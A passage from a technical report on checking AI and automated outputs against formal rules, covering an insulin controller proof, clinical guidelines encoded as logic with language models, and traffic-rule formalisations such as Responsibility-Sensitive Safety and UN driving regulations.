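This limits how quickly the controller can respond. Insulin action fades by only 2.5% a minute, and another of the six inequalities requires this fading to keep pace with changes in the controller's target. With the average values, the target can therefore change by at most 0.0001 each minute (0.025 × 0.004). Raising it from zero to 0.01, or lowering it again, would take at least 100 minutes, which is slow for a response to a large meal. Singh and colleagues do not report their gains and margins, so it is unclear whether their simulated controller met the conditions of their theorem.

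The bound on estimation errors is also weaker than the theorem requires. The sensor shows only glucose, so a filter estimates the other two quantities from the equations with population-average values. Singh and colleagues treat three standard deviations of the filter's error as a hard bound. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 exceeds that bound, and a sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. Both the filter and the proof depend on the Bergman equations, although Singh and colleagues call the controller model-free because its dosing formula needs only the patient's resting glucose level.

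In 300 simulations that used those equations and varied the patients' parameters, the meals or both, glucose always stayed in range. The simulations mostly confirm that the controller works on the model it was designed for. They are weak evidence for the value of the proof, because in a separate comparison one of the conventional controllers also kept both of its test patients in range all the time, without such a guarantee.

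A better test used the free version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which has 13 state variables instead of three. The six virtual patients spent 99.65% of their time in range while fasting and 93.40% with three unannounced meals a day. Their glucose never fell below 70. With meals, it was above 180 for an average of 6.6% of the time, or about an hour and a half a day. The theorem rules this out for the three-equation patient, but Singh and colleagues say the guarantee does not extend to the simulator's model. They leave the delays in insulin absorption and in the sensor to future work.

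## Clinical guidelines turned into executable rules

Checking an insulin dose requires a model of the patient's body. For many other medical decisions nobody has such a model, and doctors rely on guidelines, in which expert committees set out which tests and treatments to offer to which patients. A guideline is already close to a specification, and once someone translates it into logic, a program can check an AI's treatment plan against it without predicting how the patient will respond. As with the waterworks' rule about filling the tank, the hard parts are wording the rule precisely and establishing the facts it depends on.

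### From sentences to rules

NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England and Wales, advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for pancreatic cancer in people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have any of seven other symptoms, such as back pain, nausea or new-onset diabetes. As a rule, this becomes:

consider an urgent CT scan *if* the patient is at least 60 *and* has lost weight *and* has at least one of the seven symptoms.

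The logic is simple, but the program needs a yes or no for each condition, so someone must decide how much weight loss counts and over what period.

Other recommendations contain exclusions and an order of steps. NICE advises a specialised CT scan for people who have an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice. If the diagnosis is still unclear, it advises doctors to offer a PET-CT scan, an internal ultrasound with a tissue sample, or both. The exclusion becomes a negated condition, "not jaundice". The rule for the follow-up tests must check an earlier result, because they apply only if the first scan was inconclusive.

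Researchers have been designing languages for such rules since the 1990s. Arden Syntax, an early one, describes one decision at a time. Later languages describe a whole course of care as a network of tasks. *Comparing Computer-interpretable Guideline Models* (Peleg, Tu and colleagues, 2003) compares six of these, including PROforma and Asbru.

PROforma is a language for implementing medical guidelines as tasks. Each task is a plan, a decision, an action or an enquiry (a request for data). Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used it to build a system for pharmacists who monitor people with high blood pressure. An enquiry collects the readings, and decisions then determine whether the patient needs an urgent referral, a change of medicine or another visit in two, four or eight weeks. A scheduling constraint makes a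 task wait until another has finished, and a precondition is a logical test that must be true before the task can start. For example, the urgent referral waits for the decision about urgency and goes ahead only if the patient meets the criteria.

The designers intended the referral and the three return dates to be mutually exclusive, and the software around the guideline relied on this. PROforma could not state or enforce this rule, so a careless edit could have produced advice for the same patient both to see a doctor urgently and to come back in eight weeks.

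Asbru is more precise about time. An author can give each step an earliest and latest start, an earliest and latest finish, and a minimum and maximum duration.

Whatever the language, the rules depend on who formalises the guideline and how. Georg, Séroussi and Bouaud (2003), in *Does GEM-Encoding Clinical Practice Guidelines Improve the Quality of Knowledge Bases?*, tested whether marking up the text of a Canadian blood-pressure guideline first leads to better rules than writing them directly. According to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of 47 studies by Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026), the two methods produced 104 and 98 rules, and only 37% had identical logic. A proof about one rule set might not hold for the other, although both came from the same guideline.

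### Faults in the guidelines themselves

A program can search a formalised guideline for mistakes. Altammami and colleagues report that such searches have found contradictory recommendations, dead ends and overlapping medication schedules, which human reviewers often miss.

A contradiction may appear only for a particular kind of patient. Suppose one recommendation is to give a drug to everyone over 60, and another is never to give it to patients with kidney disease. Each is sensible alone, but they conflict for a 70-year-old with kidney disease. A human reader can easily overlook that case, but a program can try every combination of conditions. It can also find dead ends, such as a guideline that gives a next step for patients who have not responded to one drug but none for those who have not responded to two.

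Time limits can conflict as well. Suppose a drug must start within two hours of admission, run for at least six hours and finish before an operation that takes place five hours after admission. Even if the drug starts on admission, it cannot finish until six hours later, so nobody could follow the instructions.

The search covers only the formal model, so someone has to check the guideline text to find out whether the committee or the person who formalised it made the mistake.

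Gaps are harder to judge than contradictions. *Consequences of the Verification of Completeness in Clinical Practice Guideline Modeling* (Bouaud, Séroussi and colleagues, 2009) reports that French guidelines on high blood pressure explicitly covered only 12.6% of theoretical patient profiles. Altammami and colleagues give this figure for "traditional guidelines", which suggests a general result, though it comes from that single study.

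Recommendations backed by research evidence covered 0.5% of the theoretical profiles in that study, and recommendations based on professional agreement covered another 12.1%. Experts had to supply the advice for the rest. Yet the guidelines covered 55% of 435 real patients. A list of theoretical profiles counts a rare combination of conditions as much as a common one, whereas committees write guidelines mainly for the patients doctors see often.

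The 55% is a better guide to how often a doctor will find an answer in the text. But a programmer has to decide what the software does for every profile, including the 87.4% that the guidelines leave out. If a specialist fills those gaps, the model is complete, but most of its advice rests on that specialist's opinion. A gate should record where each rule came from, so that it can treat breaking a rule backed by trials differently from departing from one specialist's opinion.

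The French guideline on type 2 diabetes describes patients by six variables, such as current treatment and kidney function. Each variable has two to four values, which gives 192 possible patient profiles. *Using data mining techniques to explore physicians' therapeutic decisions* merged these into 16 broader profiles to look for missing rules, and studied what doctors did where the guideline offered no advice. Common practice is a reasonable starting point for a missing rule, but it is not evidence that the treatment works.

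### Converting NICE guidelines with a language model

Formalising a guideline by hand takes months. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, instead. The model first lists the medical terms in the text, such as symptoms and scans. It then defines the relations between them, such as *have* for a patient's symptoms and *offered* for a test that has already taken place. Finally, it uses these terms and relations to write the rules. Each stage produces a readable list that an expert can correct before the next stage begins.

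The method produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians used a plain-English version of the logic to compare each rule with the original text. Their agreement was good (kappa 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Only 54.8% of the staged method's lung cancer translations were judged fully correct. The pancreatic cancer translations did better, but all six worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic cancer guidelines, so lung cancer is the fairer test. A single-step method using the same examples scored 58.2% on lung cancer, a difference that could be due to chance. The staged method left fewer statements untranslated. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage because a partly wrong rule is easier to correct than a missing one, which is true as long as someone reads every rule before use.

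The team then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 short patient descriptions, or vignettes, written by oncologists. The language model turned each description into facts, and a logic solver applied the rules to them. Adding up the published results for each patient gives these totals:

| Recommendations across the 20 patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Should have appeared | 77 |
| Appeared correctly | 59 |
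| Missing | 18 |
| Appeared but should not have | 7 |

Of the system's 66 recommendations, 89.4% were correct (precision). It made 76.6% of the 77 recommendations it should have made (recall). The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 82.5%.

This result overstates how well the system would work in a clinic, because 14 of the 20 patients had at least one wrong or missing recommendation. The F1 score would be about 76% without one recommendation that applied to every patient and that the system always got right. The vignettes also triggered only about 64% of the rules, and none of the vignettes covered lung cancer.

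A gate that used this system to look for steps missing from an AI's plan could not detect the omission of any of the 18 recommendations (23% of the total) that the system failed to produce. Gupta and colleagues say that the system is not ready for clinical use and that expert review will remain necessary.

### What the conversion got wrong

The most common error was a rule that looked right but lacked a detail, such as the word "urgent". This is a serious omission in a gate. For example, NICE says the urgent CT scan should be done within two weeks, but a rule that requires only "a CT scan" would approve an appointment in three months.

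The model also mishandled the order of steps. One recommendation is to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, but the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step, so a plan that drained the duct first would pass. The model rarely invented content. Reviewers found one case in the pancreatic rules, where it had replaced an ordinary CT scan with the specialised kind mentioned nearby.

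Some statements produced no rule. For example, "Every cancer alliance should have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scanning" is an instruction to an organisation, so no fact about an individual patient can satisfy or violate it.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors on the vignettes to missing or superfluous patient facts, not to faulty rules. Seven of the 18 missing recommendations were the advice to follow an inconclusive CT scan with further tests, even though the prompt included a correct translation of that advice. Facts and rules also have to match word for word. The published prompts use both "unclear diagnosis" and "diagnosis unclear", which a solver treats as two unrelated facts.

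The solver also treats anything absent from the record as false. If nobody has recorded whether a patient has jaundice, it applies the rule for patients without jaundice. The conclusion follows logically, but the doctor may not have filled in that part of the record.

### Letting rules choose the pathway

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a system from October 2026 in which a language model reads the patient's record and fills in a list of facts. A program then applies the guideline's decision rules to those facts and selects a pathway. The model writes the treatment plan using only the part of the guideline that covers that pathway. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules as code. The researchers checked the code against the guidelines, but no independent clinicians did.

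The table compares MedDEx with the same small language model working alone. The MedGUIDE figures are the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. MEGA-CDP asks for a decision path and a conclusion, and its figures show agreement with the guideline's conclusion.

| Benchmark and model | Model alone | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, Qwen3-8B | 83.17% | 96.29% |
| MEGA-CDP, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.31% | 92.24% |
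| MedGUIDE, Qwen3-8B | 68.77% | 69.70% |
| MedGUIDE, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.65% | 69.25% |

On MedGUIDE, MedDEx beat the best competing method by less than half a point with either model. Lu and colleagues attribute the small margin to the benchmark's rules, which often allow several options and leave the language model to choose among them. MedDEx needed far fewer model calls than the methods in which several AI agents discuss a case. It made 2 calls per question, compared with about 21 for one of those methods.

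MEGA-CDP's rules were compiled from the same decision trees that define the correct answers. Its 96.29% result therefore measures how faithfully the system follows a decision tree, not whether the tree gives good medical advice. The comparison with the other methods is still fair, because they all had access to the same guideline content.

Lu and colleagues found that no prompt they tested made a language model agree with clinicians as often as the rule program did. They gave both the same facts about lung cancer patients and asked each to pick one of nine treatment scenarios. The rules matched the scenario in the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases. The model matched it in 38.3% of cases when the prompt contained only the list of scenarios, and in 59.5% when the prompt also contained the rules word for word. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help, and worked examples reduced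 its score to 35.4%.

The experiments used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, very small by late-2026 standards. A much larger model would probably follow written rules better, so the advantage of running them as code might shrink. GPT-6-Astra helped write the rules, but the study did not test how well it would follow them.

### Correct rules with the wrong facts

A rule program applies its rules the same way every time, even when the facts are wrong. For lung cancer that has not spread to distant organs, MedDEx first checks whether the patient has already had surgery intended to cure the disease. If so, it selects post-surgical treatment. Otherwise it uses the tumour and the affected lymph nodes to decide whether an operation is possible. If the language model misses a sentence saying that surgeons removed a small tumour last month, the program will apply its rules correctly and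 classify the cancer as operable, and the plan may recommend an operation the patient has already had.

Lu and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the rules fixed while making their inputs progressively worse. The figures measure agreement with the clinicians' treatment scenarios when a 7-billion-parameter model read the English records.

| How the rules received their facts | Agreement |
|---|---|
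| Structured facts, with the cancer stage calculated by rules | 67.0% |
| Language model states the stage itself | 65.3% |
| No separate staging step either | 54.5% |
| Free-text summary in place of structured facts | 24.7% |

With the poorest inputs, the same rules chose a scenario that differed from the clinician's three times out of four.

Even the full system often misread the records. The stage of a lung cancer combines the size and extent of the tumour, the lymph nodes affected and any distant spread. MedDEx calculates the stage using a published standard, but it got all three parts right in at most 31.9% of cases across the models and languages tested. The pathway can still be correct when the stage is wrong, because many neighbouring stages lead to the same treatment.

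Separating the reading of a patient's record from the application of the rules makes errors easier to trace. In one case, a surgeon had removed a 1.8-centimetre tumour, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. A competing system recorded the node as clear and calculated too low a stage, although it named the right drug. Because the system stores each step, a reviewer can see that the mistake was in reading the record, not in the rules.

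### Four truth values

MedDEx fills some gaps in the record with default values. VerClin, a system from November 2026, tracks which conditions the record leaves unresolved. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives every condition one of four values. A condition is *entailed* if the record proves it, *contradicted* if the record disproves it, *both* if the record contains evidence for and against it, and *unknown* if the record does not settle it.

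Suppose a guideline advises doctors to check for a blood clot in the lung if a patient is suddenly breathless *and* has recently spent a long time immobile, *unless* a scan has already ruled out a clot. One patient's notes describe sudden breathlessness and state that no scan has been done, but they don't mention whether the patient was immobile.

| Part of the recommendation | Value |
|---|---|
| Sudden breathlessness | Entailed |
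| Recent long period of immobility | Unknown |
| A scan has ruled out a clot (exclusion) | Contradicted |

Two conditions joined by *and* are entailed only if both are entailed. Here one is unknown, so the combination is unknown and the recommendation does not yet apply. If the guideline had joined them with *or*, the breathlessness alone would have been enough. The exclusion is contradicted, so it would not have blocked the recommendation.

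VerClin next uses a language model to assess unknown conditions that could change the result, based only on evidence from the record. If the notes mention a 13-hour flight the day before, the model can label the immobility as entailed and cite that sentence. The logic program then recalculates, and the recommendation applies. If the record contains nothing relevant, the condition remains unknown. A solver that treats missing facts as false would also have withheld the recommendation, but it would not have shown that asking the patient one question could change the answer.

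Once a recommendation's conditions are proved, an entailed exclusion blocks it, an exclusion with the value *both* leaves it unresolved, and an unknown exclusion does not block it. Proceeding despite an unknown exclusion is sensible for advice to investigate a possible clot, because a repeated scan usually does less harm than a missed clot. It would be dangerous in a gate for prescriptions. If nobody knows whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, the gate should hold a penicillin prescription until the allergy is contradicted.

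After the logical match, AI agents that represent medical specialties judge whether each recommendation suits the case, and they keep about nine in ten. GPT-5.2 then writes the answer with the accepted recommendations in its prompt, placing the riskier concerns earlier.

On HealthBench Hard, which scores answers to difficult health conversations against lists of criteria, VerClin scored 50.44. GPT-5.2 scored 45.71 when given the five most relevant guideline texts and 40.35 without them at its high reasoning setting. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' questions, VerClin scored 74.38 and GPT-5.2 with retrieved guidelines scored 69.89. The two tied at 90.52 on a third set, covering medical reasoning and safety.

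These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Fan and colleagues derived the guidelines from HealthBench's own scoring criteria, excluding the criteria for the test cases, and corrected the rules after studying failures on the same benchmarks they used for the reported results. They acknowledge that the scores measure a system fitted to those benchmarks. Without the corrections, VerClin scored 69.45 on HealthBench Professional, slightly below retrieval, so its lead there depends on the corrections. Nobody knows how well they would work on new cases.

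### Guiding, choosing and checking

VerClin uses logic to decide which recommendations to pass to the model that writes the answer, and does not check the answer itself. The model is instructed to include the accepted guidance, but Fan and colleagues state that "no constrained decoder, output checker, or retry loop enforces this instruction." The system could therefore deliver an answer that omits or contradicts a recommendation.

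The systems in this section use formal rules at different points, which matters more than the fact that they all use them.

| System | Who reads the record | Who selects the recommendations | Who writes the answer | Does a rule check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE conversion | Language model | Rules | No one; the rules' output is the answer | Not needed |
| MedDEx | Language model | Rules | Language model | No |
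| VerClin | Language model | Rules, then AI agents | Language model | No |

MedDEx restricts the model more than VerClin does, because its rules choose the pathway before the model writes the plan. But like VerClin, it relies on the model to stay within that pathway. On average, about a third of the drugs in its lung cancer plans were absent from the clinician's plan. Some may have been acceptable alternatives, but MedDEx has no step to detect those that were not.

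*Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* comes closer to a real check. It describes a program that compares the care diabetes patients received with a formalised guideline and comments on departures from it. The study tested whether the program found the same problems as three medical experts. The program reviews past care, whereas a gate would have to make the comparison before anyone acted on the plan.

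Such a gate would work best if the AI submitted its plan in a fixed form, with fields for the drug, dose, start date and duration. For the patient with the 1.8-centimetre tumour, the gate could confirm that the drug is osimertinib and that treatment lasts at least three years, as in the clinician's plan. With free text, another program would first have to extract those details and could misread them. The gate would also need to take the patient's data directly from the record, not from the AI, just as the grid gate needed meter readings that did not come from the solar units.

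### Patients with several diseases

Most guidelines deal with one disease, but many patients have more than one. A guideline on joint pain may recommend an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, while one on kidney disease advises against it. Bilici (2018), a systematic review of computer-readable guidelines for patients with several conditions, treats combining guidelines as a separate task.

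Encoding guidelines as logic can expose conflicts between them without resolving them. The NICE conversion turns "do not offer" statements into constraints that no solution may violate. If one rule requires ibuprofen and a constraint from another guideline forbids it, the solver finds no solution, and the patient receives no recommendations, not even ones unrelated to ibuprofen. To avoid this, someone has to decide in advance which guideline takes priority, or the system has to isolate the conflict and refer it to a doctor. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly as guidelines are added. Ten guidelines form 45 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when a patient has three conditions.

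### Justified departures

Guidelines recommend care for groups of patients, and a good doctor sometimes departs from them to suit a particular patient. That patient may refuse surgery, react badly to the standard drug, or care more about comfort than a few extra months of life. A check that rejected every departure from the guidelines would block some good care.

In the lung cancer experiment, MedDEx's rules disagreed with the clinician's treatment scenario in 20.1% of cases, even when the program received the correct stage. Some of these disagreements must come from misread records or from the simple keyword search used to identify the clinicians' scenarios, and others may be deliberate departures from the guidelines. Nobody reviewed the cases to separate them, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how often a strict gate would be wrong.

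The strength of a recommendation should affect the verdict. NICE generally uses "offer" for strong recommendations and "consider" for ones where the balance of benefit and harm is less certain. The converted rules preserve this distinction. A gate could require a written reason when a plan omits a test that doctors should offer, and only display a reminder when the plan omits one they should consider.

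A specification can also leave decisions open on purpose. Sutton and colleagues could have programmed their blood-pressure system to choose a second drug for patients who needed one. They left that choice to the family doctor because they expected this to win more trust.

### Keeping the rules up to date

A correct translation becomes wrong when the guideline changes. In January and April 2026, NICE updated one of the guidelines that Gupta and colleagues had used, after they submitted their paper but before it appeared. A guideline usually takes 18 to 24 months to develop, but new trials appear every day, so a formal model can match the current text exactly and still lag behind the evidence.

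Altammami and colleagues describe tools that carry over the rules for unchanged passages, so that people need to formalise only the new text. The whole rule set still needs checking again, because a new recommendation can contradict an unchanged one. Duplicates add to the risk. In PROforma, an argument for one treatment and against another had to appear twice, so a designer could update one copy and forget the other.

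Hospitals may also want their own versions of the rules. *Implementing clinical practice guidelines while taking account of changing evidence* describes ATHENA, a blood-pressure system whose rules clinical experts can edit to include new evidence or a local reading of an ambiguous passage. These edits keep the rules useful, but two hospitals that claim to follow the same guideline may enforce different specifications. Other researchers have proposed keeping local changes in a separate layer, which makes the differences visible and the core rules easier to replace.

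A shared format would let hospitals exchange rules and updates. HL7, which sets standards for health data, publishes one in *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024). But Altammami and colleagues found no study that had tested an automated component inside a working guideline programme. We therefore don't know how quickly a revised recommendation would reach the gates that depend on it, or how many errors would come with it.

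## Automated driving and traffic rules written as formulas

A program can check a treatment plan against written rules alone, but to check an automated car's driving plan it needs both a model of the traffic rules and a model of how vehicles move. Whether a car is following too closely, for example, depends on what the law expects of drivers and on how quickly the two vehicles can stop.

### The following-distance formula

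The best-known model of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, accept that no car can avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and interprets it as five rules:

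- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take right of way that others have not given.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, suppose one car follows another in a single lane and the front car brakes without warning. RSS assumes the worst behaviour within stated limits. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to react and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*.

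During its reaction time, the rear car travels *v<sub>r</sub>ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v<sub>r</sub>* + *aρ*. Stopping from that speed takes a further (*v<sub>r</sub>* + *aρ*)²/2*b*. The front car stops in *v<sub>f</sub>*²/2*B*. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances:

*d* = *v<sub>r</sub>ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v<sub>r</sub>* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v<sub>f</sub>*²/2*B*,

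or zero if this is negative. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because *B* is larger than *b*. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is the slower one from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

The table gives the results in metres for two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the front car.

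| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during its reaction time | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 | 38.5 |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Safe distance | 43.2 | 23.9 |

If the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a *proper response*. After the reaction time, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The safe distance formula allows for this braking, so the cars do not collide, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates the acceleration limit that each one imposes and obeys the strictest.

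*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for aircraft, to prove that no collisions occur along the lane. It also translated the model into Python code for a simulator, with monitors that measure how closely the simulated cars match the model.

### What the parameters decide

The proof holds for both a gap of 43 metres and a gap of 24, and physics can't determine which is right. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap at 20 metres a second, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,500 with the shorter.

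The limit on the front car's braking is also a choice, because the rear car's software cannot measure how good the front car's brakes are. Raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 5 metres to the gap. With no limit, the software would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap would grow from 43 metres to 68. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally then, and argue that regulators should set the values. These could differ between people and machines, or between dry roads and ice. With braking at 6 m/s², a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need a gap of 58 metres, and the automated car would need 24.

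*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between assertive driving, which it permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids, and notes that the line depends on what a society accepts. Two countries could therefore adopt the same proof with different parameter values, and a following distance that is legal in one could be too short in the other.

### From a vague law to temporal logic

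Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) describe traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined" in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. Their method begins with a legal study of each rule and produces a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as *always* and *until*.

Germany's road traffic regulations contain a typical example. As a rule, drivers must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. A formalisation could go through these steps:

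| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Isolate the duty | Keep a gap that allows for sudden braking |
| Name the conditions | "Ahead", "in the same lane", "safe gap" |
| Define them by measurements | For example, a gap is safe if it is at least the RSS distance *d* |
| Add time | *Always*, if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the gap is at least *d* |
| Add exceptions | The rule does not apply if that vehicle cut in during the last three seconds |

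The law's phrase "as a rule" allows for the exception but does not define it. Without an exception, a careful driver would break the rule whenever another car pulled into the gap. The programmer chose the three seconds, and during that time the formula requires nothing, so a driver who accelerated towards the other car would still comply. A second rule must therefore require the driver to restore the gap, much as the proper response does in RSS.

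The same German provision forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A program can check for a red light or a pedestrian, but no list of compelling reasons will be complete. For instance, a driver may brake because a passenger has fallen ill, which no sensor outside the car would detect.

Traffic rules also conflict with one another. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work that expressed Queensland's overtaking rules in a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. Someone still has to rank the rules, and traffic law often leaves that to the driver's judgement.

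### Comparing formulas with recorded driving

Esterle and colleagues evaluated their rules for dual carriageways on a public traffic dataset. Recordings are a natural test for such formulas, but a violation may mean either that the driver broke the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. Tailgating and a badly chosen braking limit look the same in the data, so someone has to review the violations, as engineers did with the counterexamples for ACAS X.

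Crash data help because they record an outcome that doesn't depend on the formula. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) summarises results that the European Commission presented in October 2026 from a US study of everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832.

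These scores support using distance in a specification. They also suggest that any single threshold would produce many errors, because the measure ranks about one pair in eight incorrectly.

### Checking each plan while the car drives

RSS checks the car's present situation, while online verification checks every path the car's planner proposes before the car follows it. The planner typically proposes a new path within a fraction of a second. A program predicts every position that each nearby road user could reach while obeying physics and the traffic rules. The planner must supply a fail-safe path along with the one it prefers. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a plan passes only if its fail-safe path avoids all the positions that others could occupy in the worst case.

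Suppose a car has an accepted plan to drive on for half a second and then, if necessary, brake to a stop in its lane. During that half second, the planner proposes a new plan. If it passes, the car follows it and discards the old stop. If it fails, the planner can adjust it and try again, but if nothing passes in time, the car carries out the stop it already has. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the safety argument is an induction like the one for the water tank: a car that starts with a verified way to stop always has one.

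Plans pass more often when the fail-safe path brakes harder. A car travelling at 15 m/s takes 3.75 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², and half as long at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian may walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the check has to keep the car out of the area within 7.5 metres of that person at the gentler braking rate, but only 3.75 metres at the harder one, so gentler braking rules out four times the area. The 2018 study used 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and avoiding excessive caution.

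In *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff tested online verification on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The automated car carried out only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is good evidence that the safety came from the verification rather than the planner, as a check on AI outputs requires. But "safe" meant safe as long as everyone else obeyed the law, and the recorded road users could not react to the car.

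*SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model as the planner. The model proposes manoeuvres, such as following the car ahead, and the system computes which positions the car could reach while carrying them out. To prevent collisions, the system considers every legal movement of the other vehicles, but it considers only their most likely movements when checking the car's own compliance with traffic rules. Its guarantee against collisions is therefore stronger than its guarantee of lawful driving, which can fail if another driver does something legal but unusual. Neither guarantee requires a proof about the neural network itself, unlike those in the analyses of ACAS Xu.

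### Driver models in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have to decide which collisions an automated car should be able to avoid. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier separating opposing traffic. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h and requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving.

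The original regulation, which Lexploria reproduces, sets minimum following distances in a table. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. With the reaction time and limits used above, RSS would require 33 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and 19 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². RSS leaves this braking rate open, and the regulators' choice of 26.7 metres corresponds to about 4.7 m/s².

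The regulation also prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives guidance on what is preventable by describing two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. If the model driver avoids the crash in a simulated emergency, the automated system should avoid it too.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how two models respond when another car cuts in. The first waits until that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes hard if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

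The first model's fixed delay is a weakness when the other car moves sideways quickly. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane at 0.5 metres a second, it will be 10 centimetres over the line when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 metres a second, it will be 1.25 metres over.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from the same US study of everyday driving. They reconstructed each event, removed the real driver's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash.

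| Compared with the real driver | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later and avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and no crash followed | 4 | 0 |

The other car was moving sideways relatively fast in all three crashes. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and in one of these it reacted to a car two lanes away. In an earlier test on ordinary motorway traffic, it had often braked for cars that never left their lane.

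The human drivers have a perfect record because the researchers chose events in which people had avoided a crash. They also excluded distracted drivers and those who steered out of trouble. The test can't show whether the first model would have prevented some crashes that people failed to prevent, but it does show that the model sometimes crashes where an attentive person would not. A system that only has to match the model could therefore pass while being worse than that person. A benchmark that brakes too early can avoid a crash that no reasonable driver would have seen coming, and so classify it as preventable.

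These models are specifications. This study was the first published test of them on safety-critical events, and it appeared four years after the regulation came into force.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars without driver controls. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on its performance on the road. The vehicle must also record safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

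The rules exist in two versions. The first, UN Regulation 185, falls under an agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. It cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object, although UN News expected entry into force within about a month. The second is a global technical regulation for a separate group of countries that includes the United States. According to the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each of those countries is expected to start adopting some or all of it, but may decline by giving written notice.

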